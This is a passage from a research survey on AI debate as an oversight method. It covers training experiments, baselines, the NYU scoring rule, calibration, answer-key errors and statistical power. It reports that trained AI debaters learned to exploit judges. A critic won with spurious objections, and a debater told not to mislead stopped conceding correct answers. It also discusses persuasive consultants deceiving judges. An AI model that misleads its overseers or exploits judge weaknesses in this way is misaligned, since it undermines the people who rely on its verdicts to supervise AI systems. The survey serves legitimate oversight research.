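They also describe a concurrent experiment in which another team trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. Alice's counterpart became more accurate there too, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. The two experiments differed in their models, judges, problems and rules, so it is hard to say why exploitation was worse in one.

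Training can also change how honest a debater is. Kenton and colleagues told Bob to confirm correct solutions and not to mislead the judge, although he was rewarded more when the judge rejected Alice's answer. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and he ended up behaving the same way as a version told to present the strongest case against Alice. Alice also came to follow her incentives over her instructions. When told to give wrong answers, she did so at first, and sometimes revealed this instruction in her solution. After training, she solved problems about as well as she did without the instruction, probably because a correct solution was an easier way to win.

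These results are encouraging about Alice but less so about Bob. Bob has to argue against every solution, so once Alice is right about three-quarters of the time, he argues for a false conclusion in about three debates out of four. An AI critic trained this way therefore gets much more practice at attacking correct answers than at exposing wrong ones. Human experiments usually divide the debates equally between the two.

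Being honest and well informed isn't enough to make a debater effective either. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict. Bob could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. Similarly, the honest debaters at NYU sometimes knew the right answer but didn't present the evidence for it.

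### When to stop training the debaters

A steady win rate doesn't show that debaters have stopped improving, since both sides may be improving at the same rate. Kenton and colleagues checked for this by saving copies of the model during training and matching each Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob until about 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently.

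An experimenter can't save a copy of a human debater, but can keep old debates for a similar purpose. Suppose dishonest debaters practice for three months, and a new group of judges then reads debates from the first month and the third. If the dishonest debaters win more often in the third month against honest debaters of the same standard, their skill was still growing, and the accuracy measured in the first month was too optimistic. If they don't, the experimenter can be somewhat more confident in the result. A plateau doesn't prove that no better strategy exists, because debaters, whether people or AI systems, may just have stopped finding better ones.

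Stronger critics also don't always help much. Kenton and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment that imitated training by generating several responses and keeping the most successful. Adding a critic improved the accuracy of proposed answers, but selecting for a better critic added little. Elasky and colleagues, whose models had no debate training, similarly found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement and that later rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the training study by Kenton and colleagues, letting Alice reply to Bob didn't help with the standard judge, but it helped when they weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The value of additional debate seems to depend on how much help the judge needs.

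### Which human findings hold for AI debaters

The most consistent finding is that judges are more accurate when a debater has an opponent. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that, on all nine of their tasks, AI judges were more accurate with debate than with a consultant assigned to a random side. Human judges in the COVID-19 experiment also did better with two AI debaters than with one AI consultant. NYU's GPT-4 results are an exception, but judges could detect GPT-4's lies so easily that they had little need for an opponent.

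Fair evidence also supports the finding that skilled debaters make judges more accurate, at least when the debaters can quote a hidden text. The finding doesn't hold in general. In mathematics, training produced more accurate solutions but in some conditions made the judge's verdicts less reliable. The NYU researchers measured only verdicts, because their debaters defended assigned answers and had no solutions of their own to improve. An experiment with AI debaters should report both the accuracy of solutions and the reliability of verdicts, since one can rise while the other falls.

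Some lessons from human debaters remain largely untested with trained AI systems. It is unclear whether questions from a human judge help an honest AI debater as much as they seemed to help honest human debaters at OpenAI. It is also unclear whether training would lead AI debaters to shift definitions and make long, subtly flawed arguments, as human debaters did in the physics debates. Short answers to mathematics problems give a debater less room to do either.

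The largest gap is that none of these experiments tested human judges against debaters trained on thousands of human verdicts. The training experiments all used language models as judges, and in the technology and COVID-19 experiments, people judged AI debaters that had not been trained to win debates.

Researchers could begin to fill this gap without paying for that many verdicts. They could train debaters against an AI judge, save copies at several stages, and have people judge debates between each pair of copies on the same questions, with the correct side assigned at random. If people became more accurate as the debaters improved, that would suggest the human judges are above Irving and Askell's threshold for that task. If they became less accurate, debate would be failing in the way its critics fear. Skilled human debaters could argue the same questions under the same word limits, which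 would show how well human stand-ins predict the results for AI systems. The AI debaters would still have learned an AI judge's weaknesses, and debaters trained on human verdicts might find different ones.

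## Baselines, scores and sample size

Judge accuracy of 84% is a good result if the judges would otherwise have been guessing, but a poor one if they would have got 90% right without help. Experimenters therefore compare debate with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether debate appears to work.

### What each comparison shows

Debate experiments have used four main comparisons:

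- The judge's own answer before the debate shows whether that person moved toward the truth. Carro and colleagues used it in place of a separate direct-answering group.
- Direct answering shows whether debates are worth paying for at all.
- Consultancy shows what an opponent adds.
- An expert ceiling, such as the accuracy of judges who have read the hidden text, shows how much room there was for improvement.

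Accuracy scores are easier to interpret alongside a starting point and a ceiling. The New York University (NYU) judges started near 50%, and Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 92.5%, which left room for a gain of 42.5 points. Judges reached 84% accuracy in human debates, a gain of 34 points, or 80% of the possible gain. With consultancy they reached 74%, a gain of 24 points, or 56% of the possible gain.

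The same debate result can look good against consultancy and bad against direct answering. Suppose judges answer 75 of 100 questions correctly by themselves. In consultancy, they accept the consultant's answer in 45 of the 50 cases where it is right but reject it in only 20 of the 50 where it is wrong, for 65 correct verdicts. If they get 72 right with debate, their score is 7 points higher than with consultancy but 3 points lower than with direct answering. Kenton and colleagues found this pattern in 2024 when Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters could. A reader who saw only the comparison with consultancy would have favored debate, even though the judge was more accurate without it.

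### Is the consultant a fair model of training?

The NYU consultant is a worst-case model of training on human feedback: it has the wrong answer exactly half the time, and whenever it does, it tries to mislead. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a real system may be right more often, but the even split made consultancy comparable with debate, where each answer is also equally likely to be correct.

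Sudhir and colleagues object that beating this baseline shows little more than the benefit of hearing both sides, because the baseline judge hears only the wrong side half the time. Double consultancy is one way to meet this objection. The judge hears a separate consultant for each answer, but the consultants don't respond to each other, so any remaining advantage for debate must come from the exchange between the debaters. Recchia and colleagues report that researchers who tried several baselines found double consultancy the strongest.

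The even split strongly affects the result. Judges at NYU rejected 60% of the wrong answers that human consultants defended, so they must have accepted about 88% of the right ones to reach 74% overall. At those rates, judges would have scored 84%, the same as with debate, if the consultant had been right 86% of the time. A judge who always believed that consultant would have scored 86%.

An alternative is open consultancy, in which the AI system chooses which answer to defend. Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) argues that this can work even with an untrustworthy system, provided developers train it to be as convincing as possible. Kenton and colleagues approximated open consultancy without training by selecting sessions in which the consultant was assigned the answer the model would have chosen. The model chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, and judges believed it about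 as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, where an opponent argued against the model's choice, judges caught many more of its errors but also doubted more of its correct answers.

On the hidden-text tasks, open consultancy was more accurate overall than open debate because the consultant was usually right. But training the model on those verdicts would have rewarded its mistakes almost as reliably as its correct answers. Roger also pointed out that the study by Kenton and colleagues couldn't show whether a model trained to convince people would still defend the answer it believed.

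A consultant with assigned answers is therefore too pessimistic as a model of current systems, while an untrained open consultant may be too optimistic as a model of systems trained to persuade. Assigned consultancy suits tests of whether an opponent protects the judge from a liar, and open consultancy suits tests of whether a critic would improve ordinary training. Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy, so an unfairly weak consultant can't explain the gain they found from adding a critic. In the three pairs of models where debate helped, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in the share of correct solutions it rejected.

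### The NYU scoring rule

Accuracy treats a judge who is 51% sure of the right answer the same as one who is 99% sure. Michael and colleagues asked their judges for probabilities and scored them with this rule:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of extra rounds the judge asked for. The best possible score is 0. A judge who gives the correct answer 90% after two extra rounds scores −0.15 − 0.10 = −0.25. A judge who gives each answer 50% and stops at once scores −1. If the first judge had given 90% to the wrong answer and 10% to the correct one, the score would have been −3.42.

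Under this rule, judges get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Leaving out the penalty for rounds, a judge who is 90% sure can expect an average score of −0.47 by reporting 90%. Claiming 99% lowers this to −0.68, because the occasional mistake is penalized much more heavily, and claiming 70% lowers it to −0.64. The expected loss from reporting a different probability equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reported and true beliefs, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are that is zero only when they are the same. If the score were simply the probability a judge gave to the correct answer, anyone more than 50% sure would do best to claim 100%.

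The charge of 0.05 encourages judges to stop when they are unlikely to learn much from another round. Without it, they could keep going until the debaters had quoted most of the story. A judge who is 99.5% sure should always stop, because even certainty would add only 0.045 to the expected score. A judge at 50% should continue if the next round seems likely to help, but stop if the debaters are only repeating themselves.

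Judges can do badly on these scores even when they are usually right. The average score was −0.89 in human debates, −1.16 in GPT-4 consultancies, −1.20 in GPT-4 debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. In the last three settings, judges were right between 74% and 80% of the time but would have scored better by entering 50% and leaving immediately.

Overconfidence can produce this result. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time, always claims to be 95% sure, and uses three extra rounds. The average score is about −1.07. If the same judge claimed to be 80% sure, the average would be −0.87.

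### Calibration

Michael and colleagues measured calibration, or how closely judges' confidence matches their accuracy, by sorting verdicts into 10-point confidence bands and comparing the average confidence in each band with the share of correct verdicts. The average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each band, was 11 percentage points in human debates and 16 or 17 in the other three settings. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be too cautious in human debates and too confident in human consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in every setting.

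Discarding uncertain verdicts, or giving them less weight in training, only helps if judges can tell when they are likely to be wrong. However, a well-calibrated judge isn't necessarily useful. When each answer is equally likely to be correct, a judge who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but learns nothing. At NYU, GPT-4 debates had the best calibration across all the probabilities judges gave during a session, apparently because so many were between 50% and 60%. Experimenters should therefore report calibration alongside accuracy or the average score.

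### Measuring whether honesty pays

Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing oversight methods. A developer using a method for training needs it to reward a system more for telling the truth than for lying. Their benchmark therefore asks how much better an AI system does when it argues for the true answer. They call the measure the agent score difference:

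agent score difference = log(probability given to the true answer when the system argues for it) − log(probability given to the false answer when the system argues for that)

Suppose a judge gives an honest consultant's answer 80% and a lying consultant's answer 60%. The difference in log score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29 with natural logarithms, so a consultant does better by being honest. But if the judge had to choose an answer, they would side with both consultants and be right only half the time. Accuracy alone would not reflect that this judge still gives the system some reason to be truthful.

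Accuracy can also overstate how good a judge is. If an AI system chooses which answer to argue for, a judge who always believes it will be right whenever the system is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer to grade-school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so this judge's accuracy would be above 90%. The agent score difference would be zero, because the system would score as well by arguing for a wrong answer as for the correct one.

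When identical debaters speak simultaneously, the two measures are closely related. The judge sees the same debate whichever side we follow, so a higher probability for the true answer means a lower one for the false answer. The measures differ when the judge hears only one side.

Sudhir and colleagues' experiment used a version of the measure without logarithms, equal to twice the difference between the two probabilities. The scores below are for GPT-4o mini as the judge.

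| Method | Score | Lead of true answers over false ones |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |

Debate did much better than consultancy but only modestly better than the unaided judge. Sudhir and colleagues treat the third row as a simple model of training from human feedback, which suggests that consultancy is too harsh a model of that training. They think the judge did worse in consultancy because talking with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. Consultants were also told that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, which may have contributed.

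The measure relies on current models being able to imitate both an honest and a dishonest system reasonably well. It is also an average, so a method could score well and still reward a rare but disastrous lie. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work also look at the worst cases.

### Errors in the answer key

Even a perfect judge will appear to make mistakes if the answer key is wrong. After each NYU debate, the debaters rated how correct the official answer was. They called it arguable in 10% of cases and probably or definitely incorrect in about 3%. Michael and colleagues counted the arguable cases as coin tosses, which gave them a ceiling of about 92.5% on judge accuracy.

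The researchers note that the true ceiling may be higher, because judges had to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, and participants could sometimes guess what the writer had in mind. The analysis of mistakes supports this. A ceiling of 92.5% implies about 12 unavoidable errors in 154 debates, but the researchers attributed only 13% of the wrong verdicts to bad questions, which is about 3 of roughly 24. However, they counted only questions that rested on a false assumption or had a plainly wrong answer, so arguable questions may have caused more of the wrong verdicts.

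Removing those three debates and recalculating the accuracy would be a mistake, because some verdicts on other bad questions must also have matched the key by luck, and nobody examined those. Someone who hasn't seen the verdicts should decide which questions to exclude.

Errors in the answer key also make formats look more alike. Suppose 5% of the answers in the key are wrong. A judge who finds the true answer 90% of the time matches the key 86% of the time, and one who finds it 80% of the time matches the key 77% of the time. The measured difference is 9 points instead of 10.

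### How many debates are enough

Having enough data for statistically significant results is one of the criteria in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Suppose true accuracy is 84% with debate and 74% with consultancy. An experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The standard formula for the number of debates in each condition is

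n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.74 × 0.26) / (0.84 − 0.74)² ≈ 256

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the first bracket come from the 5% and 80% requirements. The second bracket measures how much verdicts vary by chance.

The NYU study had 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies, which gave it only about a 46% chance of detecting such a difference. It did find a significant one, but the 95% confidence interval for debate's advantage runs from about 0 to 21 points. With so few debates, a difference had to be at least about 10 points to count as significant, so the study could have detected a true advantage of 5 points only by overestimating it. Reliably detecting a 5-point advantage, such as 84% against 79%, would take about 940 debates per condition.

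### Repeated stories, questions and judges

The formula assumes that each debate provides independent evidence. If one person judges 100 debates, the result may reflect that person more than it reflects debate. Similarly, a confusing story can distort the results of every debate about it.

When outcomes in the same group are correlated, a common correction divides the number of debates by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of debates in each group and r is the correlation. The NYU study had about eight human debates per participant. If verdicts by the same judge had a correlation of 0.05, the 154 debates would provide as much information as about 114 independent ones.

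The NYU researchers also used several questions from each story and sometimes held several debates on one question. They found little sign that outcomes depended on the story or question. When they adjusted for differences between judges, debate's advantage over consultancy was still significant, but barely (p = 0.0487). That calculation didn't adjust for repeated stories or debaters, so the result is less certain than it would be if the debates were independent.

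AI models make it easy to run many debates, but the number of distinct questions can still be small. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study used about five million model calls but only 128 questions for each task. Running more debates on the same questions reduces the effect of luck in individual debates, but doesn't show how well the method would work on other questions. Carro and colleagues had each participant judge only one debate, so no judge was repeated, but the debates covered only ten general topics.

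Experimenters can get more from a limited supply of questions by testing each one in both formats with different judges. A hard question then lowers accuracy in both formats, so the comparison between them is more precise. Elasky and colleagues compared formats this way.

### Does "A beats B" carry over?

Irving and Askell doubted that an absolute result from simple tasks, such as 90% confidence that a format favors the truth, would hold for advanced AI systems. They thought a relative result, such as "format A is reliably better than format B", was more likely to carry over, and developers could still use it to choose a format.

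Later experiments with human judges allow a rough test:

| Questions | Who argued | Accuracy with debate | Lead over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (NYU) | People | 84% | +10 points |
| Stories (NYU) | GPT-4 | 78% | −2 points |
| COVID-19 claims | GPT-4o | 70% | +10 points |
| Technology | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | +9 points |

Accuracy with debate varied by 26 points, while debate's lead over consultancy was 9 or 10 points in three of the four cases. This supports Irving and Askell, although the lead in the technology experiment wasn't statistically significant and the close agreement between the three leads is partly luck. AI judges also did better with debate than with consultancy, on Kenton and colleagues' tasks and in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*.

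How debate ranks depends on the baseline. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments as favoring debate over a consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time, but open consultancy beat debate on the hidden-text tasks. The comparison between debate and direct answering generalizes even less well, because its result changed with the task and the judge.

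Irving and Askell were mainly thinking of different ways to structure a debate, for which there is less evidence. In NYU's pilot debates without questions from the judge, basic confusions went uncorrected, and honest debaters often agreed to stop too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been. But Kenton and colleagues report that Khan and colleagues found no benefit from the judge's questions in debates between AI models, with either human or AI judges. An advantage that comes from correcting human debaters' habits may disappear when AI systems debate instead.

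A ranking also can't show that the better format is good enough. If format A gives the right answer 60% of the time and format B 50%, a developer should prefer A but shouldn't rely on it. Experimenters can test whether a ranking is likely to last by repeating the comparison with increasingly skilled debaters. If A's lead stays the same or grows, there is some reason to expect it to hold for stronger AI systems. If it shrinks, the ranking may reverse with debaters more skilled than any in the experiment.
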